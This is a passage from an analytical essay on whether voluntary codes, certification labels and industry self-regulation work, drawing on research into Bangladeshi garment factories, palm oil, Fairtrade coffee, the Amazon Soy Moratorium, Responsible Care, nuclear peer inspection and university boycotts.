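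After about five months, the factories in the programme complied better with the law on committees by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average factory ahead of 59 per cent of the others. An index of safety conditions and awareness improved by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average factory ahead of about 56 per cent. In the 62 factories with medical clinic records, the share of workers seeking care fell by 15 to 16 per cent. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor, probably because stronger committees made people more willing to report them.

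Boudreau found no sign that factories paid for the committees by cutting wages or jobs, and productivity did not measurably fall. But almost all the benefit went to factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Several months later, compliance was still higher, but the gain in safety was no longer statistically significant.

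These are modest results for a programme with unusually strong backing. Every factory in the trial already had elected worker representatives and was under the Alliance's other safety programmes, so there may have been less left to improve. The trial also could not test whether committees prevent deaths, because nobody died at any of the 84 factories during it. It showed that joint pressure from buyers can make unbranded factories obey a law that their own government does not enforce, but that some factories lack the management skills to respond, even when they risk losing orders.

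The trial included only Alliance suppliers, so it cannot show whether the Accord's binding promises produced safer factories than the Alliance's voluntary ones.

### Factories without branded customers

The Accord and the Alliance covered 60 to 70 per cent of Bangladesh's clothing sector, and the government supervised the rest with support from the ILO. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that by mid-2017 only 210 of 1,549 factories under government supervision (about 14 per cent) had formed the safety committees required by law. Some of these factories may have had foreign customers that had joined neither scheme, but the Alliance did not check the factories' committees.

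However, supplying a well-known company did little by itself. In mid-2016, before the Alliance's programme began, the factories in the trial's sample were already making clothes for Western retailers, but only 20 per cent of them had complied with the same law. The gap appeared when the buyers began to insist on this particular rule.

Suspension can also cause leakage. A suspended factory could no longer sew for the Alliance's 29 members, but it could look for buyers with looser requirements. Boudreau did not follow the suspended factories, so it is unclear how often this happened.

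In Indonesia, the gains from the campaigns went to plants with foreign owners or foreign customers. Domestic clothing and footwear plants raised yearly wages by $154 between 1990 and 1996, slightly less than the $178 at domestic plants in other industries. The clothing and footwear plants did not have to match the targeted factories' wages, even though they employed similar workers. This is what the claim about unbranded producers predicts for firms with no branded buyer.

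Workers do not seem to expect exporting alone to improve factory jobs. *Exporting, Firm-specific Institutions, and Labor Conditions* (Guasti, Amengual and Distelhorst, 2024) surveyed 2,500 garment workers in Morocco about what they would expect from different kinds of factory. Where nobody monitored labour conditions, workers expected no difference between jobs with more and less connection to world markets. They know the industry better than most people who write codes for it, but their expectations could still be wrong.

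The closest to a direct test of the brand argument comes from Cambodia, where the ILO inspected all the exporting clothing factories under the same law. Chikako Oka studied 344 of them between 2006 and 2008. Vandenbroucke reports that factories complied better if they sold to buyers who worried about their reputation, and that these buyers invested more in their suppliers because they feared consumers. Buyers who cared mainly about cost tended to shop around. The factories were equally unknown to shoppers, so the difference lay in their buyers. Some of it may have come from cautious brands choosing factories that were already well run, rather than from anything the brands changed there. In another study, Oka found that such buyers rewarded compliance with longer relationships.

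## How certification reaches farms and mills that consumers never see

A clothing brand can send an inspector to the factory that sews its shirts, but a biscuit maker would struggle to do the same for its palm oil. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues found in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (2026) that the average refining company in Indonesia buys from 138 mills a year, and that only about half of those trading relationships last from one year to the next. Each mill presses fruit from several plantations. With certification, an outside body inspects the producer and issues a certificate, so buyers can look for the certificate without needing to know the producer.

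### A label in place of a brand

Fairtrade coffee has all the usual parts of a certification scheme, as Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022) describe in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*. An international body writes the standard, which covers democratic management, pesticides and the treatment of hired workers. A separate company inspects the producers and issues a certificate that usually lasts a year. Every importer and exporter who handles the coffee must also hold a certificate, which creates a chain of custody, a record linking the product to where it was made. The buyer pays at least a minimum price, $1.40 a pound for ordinary washed arabica, plus a premium of 20 cents that the growers must spend on community projects or better production.

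A co-operative that breaks the rules can lose this extra income. The label therefore serves the same purpose as the brand in Klein and Leffler's model, even though shoppers don't know the co-operative's name. Diller (1999) writes in *A social conscience in the global marketplace?* that firms in industries with little brand loyalty have sometimes shared the cost of a label because none of them could build a reputation alone. One weakness is that coffee producers have paid for their own inspections since 2004, which gives the inspecting company some reason not to fail them.

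Chains of custody differ in how closely they follow the goods. Suppose a refinery receives 1,000 tonnes of palm oil, 200 of them from certified plantations, and a biscuit maker wants 200 certified tonnes. There are three common ways to supply them.

| Method | What happens to the oil | What the biscuit maker can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Segregated supply | The refinery keeps the 200 certified tonnes in separate tanks | The oil in its biscuits came from certified plantations |
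| Mass balance | The refinery mixes all 1,000 tonnes and sells no more than 200 as certified | It paid for 200 tonnes of certified production, but its biscuits may contain little certified oil |
| Traded certificates | The plantations sell their oil as ordinary oil and sell certificates for 200 tonnes separately | It supported 200 tonnes of certified production, but its own oil could have come from anywhere |

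Segregation costs the most because it needs separate tanks, lorries and ships. It also lets a company claim that the oil in its product came from certified plantations, which shoppers probably assume every label means. The forest may benefit equally from all three methods, since certified plantations produce the same 200 tonnes under each. But a biscuit maker that relies on mass balance or certificates may still be buying oil from a plantation that is clearing forest.

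### Carpets without child labour

Few people could name the maker of a hand-knotted carpet, even one they own. In the late 1980s European campaign groups called for a boycott of Indian carpets after reports that employers overworked, underfed and mistreated the children who wove them. Bachman (2003) explains in *The (Limited) Case for Boycott Threats, Boycotts, and Selective Purchasing* that the boycott punished all manufacturers because shoppers could not tell which ones used children. It also damaged the reputation of carpets from Iran, which had almost eliminated child labour from the trade, but had little effect in Pakistan, Nepal and Morocco, where children also wove. Indian employers dismissed children without helping them, and some of the children ended up worse off. The organisers eventually called off the boycott.

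Four carpet schemes began in 1994 and 1995. Rugmark and Kaleen put a label on the back of each carpet, which gave shoppers a way to tell carpets apart. Care & Fair and STEP put signs in shops and said they collected money from participating companies to pay for schools and clinics in weaving areas. A shopper who saw one of these signs could conclude that the shop supported a good cause, but not that an adult had woven a particular carpet.

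Large European stores began to stock some labelled carpets, but only a few small family shops did. Bachman explains that the large stores had central purchasing departments and feared that a boycott would stigmatize their names. This supports the brand argument, since the store had the brand that the weaver lacked. But the threat of import bans had also helped to persuade Indian exporters to accept Rugmark, and a chain with one purchasing department is easier to sign up than a hundred small shops. Bachman found few thorough evaluations of such labels, so the evidence is mostly about adoption, with little on how many children stopped weaving.

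In the football industry, by comparison, famous companies sold the balls. In 1996 campaigners attacked brands such as Adidas and Nike over children stitching balls in Sialkot, Pakistan, hoping the brands would press their little-known suppliers. The boycott had no known effect on sales, but by 1997 the brands and their suppliers had agreed on a plan to remove children from the industry. Reporters still found children making footballs in 2002.

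### The arithmetic of sorting

A label can be accurate without changing how goods are produced, because buyers may fill their orders from producers who already meet the standard. Suppose that 20 out of 100 equal-sized farms already comply. If buyers want certified goods from 15 farms, auditors certify 15 of those 20, and the label covers 15 per cent of the market without any farm changing its practices.

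If 20 farms already comply and buyers want certified goods from 40, up to 20 more farms have to change. Fewer will change if the compliant farms expand or if some of the new ones deceive the auditor. If buyers want certified goods from 90 farms, up to 70 have to change. Early purchases therefore do the least good, even though every buyer can make the same claim.

Leakage can then undo part of the improvement. Suppose each of the 80 farms that don't comply clears 10 hectares of forest a year, or 800 hectares in all. If 20 of them stop, clearing falls to 600 hectares. But buyers who don't require certificates still want the crops those 20 farms would have grown on the new land, so they pay other farms to grow them. If the remaining 60 farms clear an extra 100 hectares in total, half the gain disappears. Leakage can't happen as easily when buyers want 90 certified farms, because the buyers who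 don't require certificates take the produce of only ten.

Farms can produce more certified goods than buyers want. If 40 farms are certified but buyers want certified goods from only 15, the 40 have to share the premium meant for 15 and may not recover the cost of complying.

### Palm oil and timber in Indonesia

About a fifth of the world's palm oil is certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), whose members include companies and campaign groups. Its standard has banned new planting on primary forest since November 2005, but it allowed growers to clear some logged and degraded forest. In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (2018), Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues used satellite images to track forest loss on certified and uncertified plantations from 2001 to 2015. They matched each certified plantation with uncertified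 ones with similar characteristics, including past forest loss, and compared how clearing changed after certification.

Certification cut the rate of deforestation by a third. Certified plantations lost 6.6 per cent of their forest a year, and Carlson and colleagues estimate that they would have lost 9.8 per cent without certification. They found no effect on clearing in peatland, where their sample was small, and no convincing effect on fires.

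A third is a substantial effect, but it applied to very little forest. In 2000, forest covered 12 per cent of the land on plantations that were later certified, compared with 36 per cent on the others. By 2015, certified plantations held less than 1 per cent of the forest left on Indonesian oil palm plantations, and certification had saved about 21 square kilometres. This resembles the case of the 15 farms. Companies usually certified their oldest plantations first, and these had the least forest left.

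Carlson and colleagues suggest that some companies may also have cleared land early to avoid the rules. Around 97 per cent of the forest loss on certified plantations happened before the company announced it would seek a certificate. When the researchers instead matched plantations on their history up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, they found that future members cleared 36 per cent more than similar plantations in the period four to eight years before certification. With this matching, the estimated reduction after certification shrank to 20 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. But the future members' plantations may just have been at a busier stage of development.

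Many palm oil companies have gone beyond certification and promised to buy no oil from newly deforested land. By 2020 these promises covered about 83 per cent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, so they could be expected to have a large effect. Stigler and colleagues tested this by tracing plantations to the companies that owned the mills they supplied. Companies that made promises largely kept them, but deforestation for oil palm fell almost as much on plantations linked to companies that made none. It fell from 7.10 per cent a year in 2001–2012 to 0.48 per cent in 2018–2020 in the first group, and from 7.12 to 0.62 per cent in the second.

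Stigler and colleagues think there was little clearing left to prevent. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of the land on either kind of plantation. Palm oil prices were low from 2018 to 2020, and the government had restricted new plantations. Growers without a promise may also have stopped clearing so that they could sell to the big refiners later, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of the promises. When Stigler and colleagues classified plantations by the refiners that bought their oil, they again found no significant difference, but that comparison is less reliable because mills change customers so often. They also cite research that found that clearing outside Indonesia's official forest estate offset the reductions from RSPO certification.

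Certified timber has a somewhat better record in the same country. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies logging companies that meet its standards for managing forests. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) matched similar villages in certified and uncertified logging areas of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, and compared how they changed between 2000 and 2008. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and air pollution by 31 per cent, with no significant effect on fires. However, the area of forest broken up by small gaps grew by 4 square kilometres on average. Certified loggers still cut down trees, so certification can reduce deforestation without keeping the forest intact.

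### Fairtrade coffee in Costa Rica

Fairtrade is supposed to raise growers' incomes, so its success depends on how much of their coffee buyers will take at the higher price. Dragusanu and colleagues followed all 329 coffee mills in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014 and compared each mill with itself over time. They also used the fact that Fairtrade's guaranteed minimum price matters only when the world price falls below it, as it did in nine of those years. A mill that joined because it was well run would do well every year, but a real effect of the minimum price should appear mainly in years when world prices were low.

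In those years certification raised export prices by 7.5 cents a pound, on an average price of $1.47. In other years it had no detectable effect on prices. The benefit in bad years would have been much larger if certified mills had been able to sell all their coffee as Fairtrade. For every extra cent that Fairtrade offered above the world price, they received only 0.11 cents on average, which implies that they sold about 11 per cent of their eligible coffee under the label and the rest at the ordinary price. Dragusanu and colleagues cite a study of Guatemalan co-operatives that found a similar shortfall, in which growers received about 10 cents of a possible 60.

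Selection into certification seems to have worked differently for coffee than in the palm oil case. Managers of four co-operatives said that producers often turned to Fairtrade when they had trouble selling their coffee any other way, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified mills would understate Fairtrade's benefits.

Dragusanu and colleagues estimate that an average level of certification in a district raised farm owners' incomes by 2.2 per cent and lowered the incomes of people who transported, stored and sold coffee by 2.6 per cent, partly because co-operatives took over their work. Pickers and farm labourers, the poorest people in the industry, made up 61 per cent of the workforce and had no measurable gain. The farm owners' gain may be hard to repeat elsewhere, because Costa Rican law controls how much of the sale price a mill can keep.

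Ethical consumers can reach growers they don't know, but Fairtrade reached few buyers and raised farmers' incomes only slightly. The most effective agreement of this kind put no label on the final product and paid farmers no premium.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking the soy traders Cargill, ADM and Bunge to deforestation in the Amazon. Few people knowingly buy anything from a soy trader, and most soy becomes animal feed. But the traders' customers included food companies with brands to protect, and Greenpeace campaigned against McDonald's in Europe for selling chickens raised on Amazon soy. McDonald's and other food companies then pressed the traders to act.

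By July the traders had given in, and two associations that handled 90 per cent of Amazon soy announced that their members would stop buying soy from newly deforested land there, at first for two years. They later moved the cut-off date from July 2006 to July 2008, and in 2016 they renewed the agreement indefinitely. According to Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, a group of traders, campaigners and government agencies compared satellite maps of soy fields with the government's deforestation maps each year. They used a public land register to identify the farms responsible and put them on a list that traders had to check before buying.

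The government was tightening its own controls at the same time, so a fall in deforestation alone could not show that the moratorium worked. Because the moratorium covered only soy and only the Amazon, Heilmayr and colleagues could compare it with other land and another region. After 2006, the annual deforestation rate in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. In the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna where the moratorium did not apply, the difference was 0.42 points, presumably due to other causes such as soy prices or law enforcement. Subtracting this leaves 0.56 points for the moratorium. The full model, which allows for other differences between places, gives an estimate of 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32.

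By this estimate, the moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35 per cent and saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, plus or minus about 9,000. The corresponding figure for palm oil certification was 21 square kilometres. Soy farmers could keep expanding because there was plenty of old pasture to plant. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the area under soy in the Amazon more than tripled while new soy fields replaced almost no forest directly.

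The agreement succeeded largely because a few traders bought nine-tenths of the crop. Farmers who planted soy on newly cleared land could not sell it to those traders, so the agreement covered thousands of farms without requiring them to sign anything. It worked by shutting farmers out of the market, whereas Fairtrade tries to reward them. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the moratorium and in nearby areas outside it.

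The soy moratorium also depended heavily on the state. Traders could hardly have identified which farms to turn away without the government's satellite data and land records. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant effect where the moratorium's working group did not monitor soy and farms were not on the land register. Where the group monitored soy and farms were registered, the deforestation rate fell by 1.53 percentage points.

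### Where the clearing moved

Soy farmers could have responded by clearing the Cerrado instead. Around a fifth of new soy fields there replaced native savanna in the years after the moratorium began, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). But soy was spreading in the Cerrado anyway, so this figure does not prove that the moratorium pushed clearing there. Heilmayr and colleagues tested for such displacement and found that clearing on soy-suitable land had not risen near the Amazon border compared with land further away. They also found no increase in clearing in unmonitored parts of the Amazon, or in clearing for other purposes on soy farms.

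An earlier study of the Amazon soy moratorium could not rule out that it had shifted deforestation to distant parts of Brazil or to other countries. Rausch and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, acknowledge evidence that the moratorium moved some pressure to regions such as the Cerrado, but they still consider it the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever. Extending it to the Cerrado would have been harder because companies with their own commitments handled less than half of the region's soy exports.

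### How the agreement collapsed

Many Brazilian farmers resented the moratorium because it was stricter than the law. The law requires Amazon landowners to keep 80 per cent of their land as forest and lets them clear the rest, but the traders refused soy from any newly cleared land. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, passed a law to withdraw tax breaks from companies that took part. In 2025 Brazil's antitrust authority temporarily suspended the moratorium and exposed its members to possible fines, as Brasil de Fato reports in *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). The authority was acting on a complaint from a congressional committee whose chairman grows soy.

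The Mato Grosso law took effect on 1 January 2026. Within days the main traders' association, whose members include ADM, Bunge, Cargill and Louis Dreyfus, announced that it was leaving the moratorium, according to Bloomberg's *Top Soy Traders Exit Pact That Protects Amazon Forests* (2026). Individual companies could have stayed in and given up the tax breaks. By July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* that in August the court ruled that the agreement was constitutional but that states could deny tax breaks to companies that followed it.

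State estimates put the tax breaks at about 4 billion reais ($744 million) a year, according to the Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* (2026). The traders left openly, so the chance of detection, *p*, was 100 per cent. They evidently expected to lose less business by leaving than they would have lost in tax breaks and possible fines by staying. They may also have expected customers to blame the state. Food brands had been able to push the traders into an agreement when compliance cost little, but could not keep them in it after a government raised that cost.

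Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the moratorium will cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that. The forecast assumes that the agreement would have kept working as well as it did in its first decade. WWF-Switzerland, part of a conservation group that campaigned for the moratorium, helped to fund the work. Many of the traders still have their own deforestation promises, but each company can now decide how to check them.

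### Buyers who do not ask

China is the largest customer for Brazilian soy and gets 70 per cent of its soy imports from Brazil, according to DW's *Brazil's Soy Industry Gives Deforestation a Green Light*. Chinese importers have generally asked for less proof of origin than European ones, although Rausch and colleagues see some signs of interest in sustainability standards. This made little difference while the moratorium lasted, because traders rejected soy that did not meet the standard at the farm, whether it was bound for Europe or China. A Chinese pig farmer therefore received soy that met the standard without having asked for it.

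Without a common rule, it matters again where the soy is sold. A European Union law, which politicians have weakened and delayed, is meant to ban soy from land deforested after 2020. The United States cited the Mato Grosso law in June 2026 as part of its case for a 25 per cent tariff on Brazil. These measures may push traders to keep clean soy for customers who demand it, but they can sell the rest elsewhere. Rausch and colleagues warn against this split because most soy farmers already work land cleared long ago. Suppose 80 of 100 soy farms meet the standard and careful buyers want soy from 40. Those buyers can fill every order without any farm changing its practices, and the 20 farms that don't meet the standard can keep clearing forest and sell to buyers who don't ask about it.

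## Industry codes in sectors without consumer brands

Companies that buy sulphuric acid by the tanker care mostly about purity and price, and few shoppers have heard of the companies that make it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported asking business students in New York whether they recognised the names or brands of American chemical companies. On average, fewer than 4 per cent recognised a given company. Yet this industry wrote Responsible Care, one of the best-known voluntary codes in the world, so it must have had some reason other than its reputation with shoppers.

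### A reputation that companies share

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so the companies had a collective reputation. A Dow Chemical vice president said that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

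The main American chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to follow it. The programme had begun in Canada, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Nash observes that American trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public and the government distrust. By her account, an industry's bad reputation leads to a code, whether or not shoppers know the individual companies.

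Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how accidents at chemical companies affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal, and followed share prices for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them 1.1 per cent, or $22 million for a company worth $2 billion, and afterwards almost nothing. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4 per cent on average over the whole period, so in the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care, other companies lost almost as much as the company responsible.

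Companies that share a reputation all benefit from a safer industry, but each may still lack a financial reason to invest in safety. Suppose an industry has 100 equal companies, and each can spend $10 million on safety to prevent accidents that would cost the industry $50 million. If all 100 would share that loss equally, a company that spends the money saves itself only $500,000. Each company therefore leaves the spending to others, which is called free riding, and the industry loses $5 billion that $1 billion of safety spending would have prevented. A company that made up a quarter of the industry would save itself $12.5 million, so it would spend the money whatever the others did. This may be why large companies and those that specialised in chemicals were especially likely to join Responsible Care.

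Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme existed. They think better communication was the reason, since members gave thousands of plant tours and the association spent millions on advertising. However, members were no better protected than non-members from accidents elsewhere, so a company could stay out, save the cost of the code and still benefit from the calmer public mood. The study compares the periods before and after the programme began, so another change around 1990 could also explain the improvement, although Barnett and King found no sign that investors were forgetting Bhopal.

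### What members did about pollution

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste but could choose their own targets, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied it. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

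Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names two dangers for self-regulation programmes besides free riding. Companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and members may sign the code without doing what it requires. King and Lenox found evidence of the first danger, as companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join.

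To test whether members then did what the code required, King and Lenox followed about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the same public figures on toxic releases as the studies of the EPA's 33/50 programme, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The industry cut its weighted releases by nearly half. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but only by about 2 points among members.

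Membership may not have caused members' slower progress. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, or may already have made the easiest cuts. In a stricter analysis, which controlled for differences between companies that stayed constant over time, members' slower progress relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant. But neither analysis gave any sign that the programme had helped. Companies with better-known names were more likely to join, which is consistent with the brand argument, but they did not improve significantly faster.

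In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger doubted that this analysis dealt properly with selection. They pointed out that the stricter test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Their own method relied on the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If Dow comes under local pressure at a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana then enters the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method would fail if cleaner techniques developed in New Jersey soon spread to Louisiana.

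Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

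The same two researchers found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

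Collective reputation may explain why accidents fell but pollution did not. An explosion makes the news and hurts every company in the industry, so members have reason to help each other prevent one. Routine pollution releases are listed in a public database that few people read. If this is right, an industry code works best on the failures that damage the whole industry's reputation, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. This explanation is tentative because the size of the effect on accidents is so uncertain.

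### What outside certification changed

The industry responded to the criticism. In 2002 its association told a student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside auditor. Andrew King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's work with helping the programme achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

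Researchers have found no measurable benefit from the auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 members' and non-members' plants before and after 2005 and detected no effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents in records from 1,136 plants.

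One likely reason is that, as with ISO 14001, a plant with a good management system can pass even if its emissions are high. Another is that the penalty hardly changed. A company that failed could lose its trade association membership, but its customers kept buying the same chemicals.

The programme is still running, and nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so it does not show how much of the fall is due to the code.

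### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

Few people know which nuclear plant supplies their electricity, and in the 1980s most American households could not have switched suppliers anyway. Yet many people consider the American nuclear industry the most successful case of self-regulation. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the shares of electricity companies in general fell. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its first chairman explained that an accident at any plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea.

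The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to evaluate and grade each nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other electricity companies, who know how a well-run control room operates. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare, which embarrasses those with badly run plants in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so companies with bad grades pay more for insurance.

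Regular expert inspection brings *p* in the inequality from the shoe example close to 100 per cent for problems that an inspector can see. The loss *L* includes higher premiums and the disapproval of colleagues, but the largest part comes from the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can close a plant, and INPO can share its findings with the commission. King and Lenox report that INPO had done so twice, and that the commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

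The chemical industry could not easily have copied the nuclear industry's arrangement. Only a few dozen companies ran nuclear plants, compared with about 1,500 chemical companies, so each had a large stake in the industry's reputation and none could go unnoticed. Electricity companies also mostly had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by telling each other how to run a reactor safely, whereas a chemical company that shares a better process may be helping a competitor.

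Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but nobody can measure its effect the way Finger and Gamper-Rabindran measured Responsible Care's, because nearly every company joined at the same time and there were no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without INPO. Some of INPO's influence also came from a regulator that was already powerful.

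### Business customers and ISO 14001

A large customer can make demands that thousands of small ones cannot. ISO 14001 spread partly through such demands. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get their factories certified within the next few years. A maker of brake parts has no reputation among drivers to protect, but losing Ford as a customer could seriously hurt its business. Ford could also ask for the certificate rather than rely on journalists to uncover a breach.

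According to Barnett and King, a certificate is useful to buyers only if it is too expensive for bad firms to get, an independent auditor checks it, and buyers can reward the firms that have it. They note that research supports this account for ISO standards. Responsible Care met none of these conditions in its early years. It was open to heavy polluters, had no outside auditor, and gave members no more protection than non-members had.

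The environmental results are positive but modest. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified American plants with others, correcting for selection, and found that certified plants reduced their toxic releases more and complied better with air pollution law. Because Ford asked for a certificate rather than lower emissions, small effects are to be expected here too, in line with what Coglianese and Nash generally reported.

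### Universities and Fruit of the Loom

American universities are another kind of large customer. They license clothing companies to print their names and logos on sweatshirts, and many of the contracts include a labour code. *Stitching Together* (Kumar and Mahoney, 2014) describes how students and Honduran workers used these contracts against Fruit of the Loom. The case shows that a company may respond much faster when institutions withdraw their business than when individual shoppers do, but Fruit of the Loom has a famous brand, so the case can't show that codes work without one.

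In 2007 workers at Jerzees de Honduras, a factory owned by Fruit of the Loom, began to organise a union. Managers dismissed 25 of them. Pay negotiations broke down on 3 October 2008, and five days later the company announced that it would close the factory, its only one with a union. Labour monitors concluded that the company wanted to get rid of the union, although it could cite the financial crisis as a reason. The factory closed in January 2009 and 1,200 people lost their jobs.

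The day after the closure, two union leaders were at the University of Maryland to begin a speaking tour that the student group United Students Against Sweatshops had helped organise. As many as 132 universities joined the boycott, although some had no contract to cancel and only promised not to sign one. Kumar and Mahoney estimated that the business was worth more than $50 million. Campaigners also persuaded the sports chain Sports Authority to stop selling the company's products, and two of the workers knocked on the door of Warren Buffett, whose holding company owned Fruit of the Loom.

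In November 2009 the company agreed to reopen the factory, rehire the 1,200 workers, pay them compensation and stay neutral if workers at its other Honduran factories wanted a union. The union later negotiated raises of 19.5, 7 and, for most workers, 9.5 per cent, a combined increase of about 40 per cent before inflation. By 2013 it estimated that most workers earned over 8,000 lempiras ($395) a month, against a legal minimum of about 5,000. At that rate, 1,200 workers would earn about $5.7 million a year. The $50 million in contracts was revenue rather than profit, but its size relative to the wage bill suggests why the company might prefer to settle.

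The company had made concessions on union rights, where ordinary factory codes have their worst record. The universities' codes had not protected unions on their own either, since a code that lets customers leave for any reason gives workers little security. At the BJ&B factory in the Dominican Republic, an earlier campaign had won workers a union contract, but the brands gradually moved their orders to cheaper factories, and the factory closed in 2007.

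Kumar and Mahoney, who took part in the Fruit of the Loom campaign, acknowledge that it had unusual advantages. The company owned the factory, so it could not blame a contractor. It also employed over 20,000 people in Honduras and El Salvador and had invested heavily in textile mills there, which are much harder to move than sewing machines. Most clothing companies could leave a country more easily.

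Later campaigns had some success with contract factories. Two Honduran factories that sewed for Nike closed in 2009, owing workers $2.2 million in severance and other benefits. Nike at first said the factories were responsible, but it agreed to pay in 2010 after several universities cancelled their contracts. Adidas held out longer over an Indonesian factory whose owner had fled, and settled in 2013. These victories were smaller than the one at Fruit of the Loom, because workers received only money they were already owed and none of the factories reopened as a result.

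### The threat of a law

Companies may also adopt a code because they expect a law if they don't. In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how much companies would have to do to prevent one. In their model, citizens can win strict regulation, but organising and lobbying for it take time and money. If companies voluntarily do enough first, citizens no longer find it worthwhile to lobby.

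Suppose a strict law would be worth $50 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. People would campaign, for a net gain of $20 million. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth slightly more than $20 million, the law would add less than $30 million, so campaigning would no longer be worth the cost. The public gains slightly more than it would have by campaigning, and companies avoid the stricter law. If campaigning cost more than $50 million, companies could do nothing and still face no law. The model therefore predicts the weakest codes where the public is least organised, because campaigning costs more there, whether or not the companies have well-known brands.

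Maxwell and his colleagues found that companies in the United States cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups was higher. They treated membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. But people who join such groups may also complain to the local plant manager or avoid certain products, so some of the effect could have come from pressure by neighbours or shoppers.

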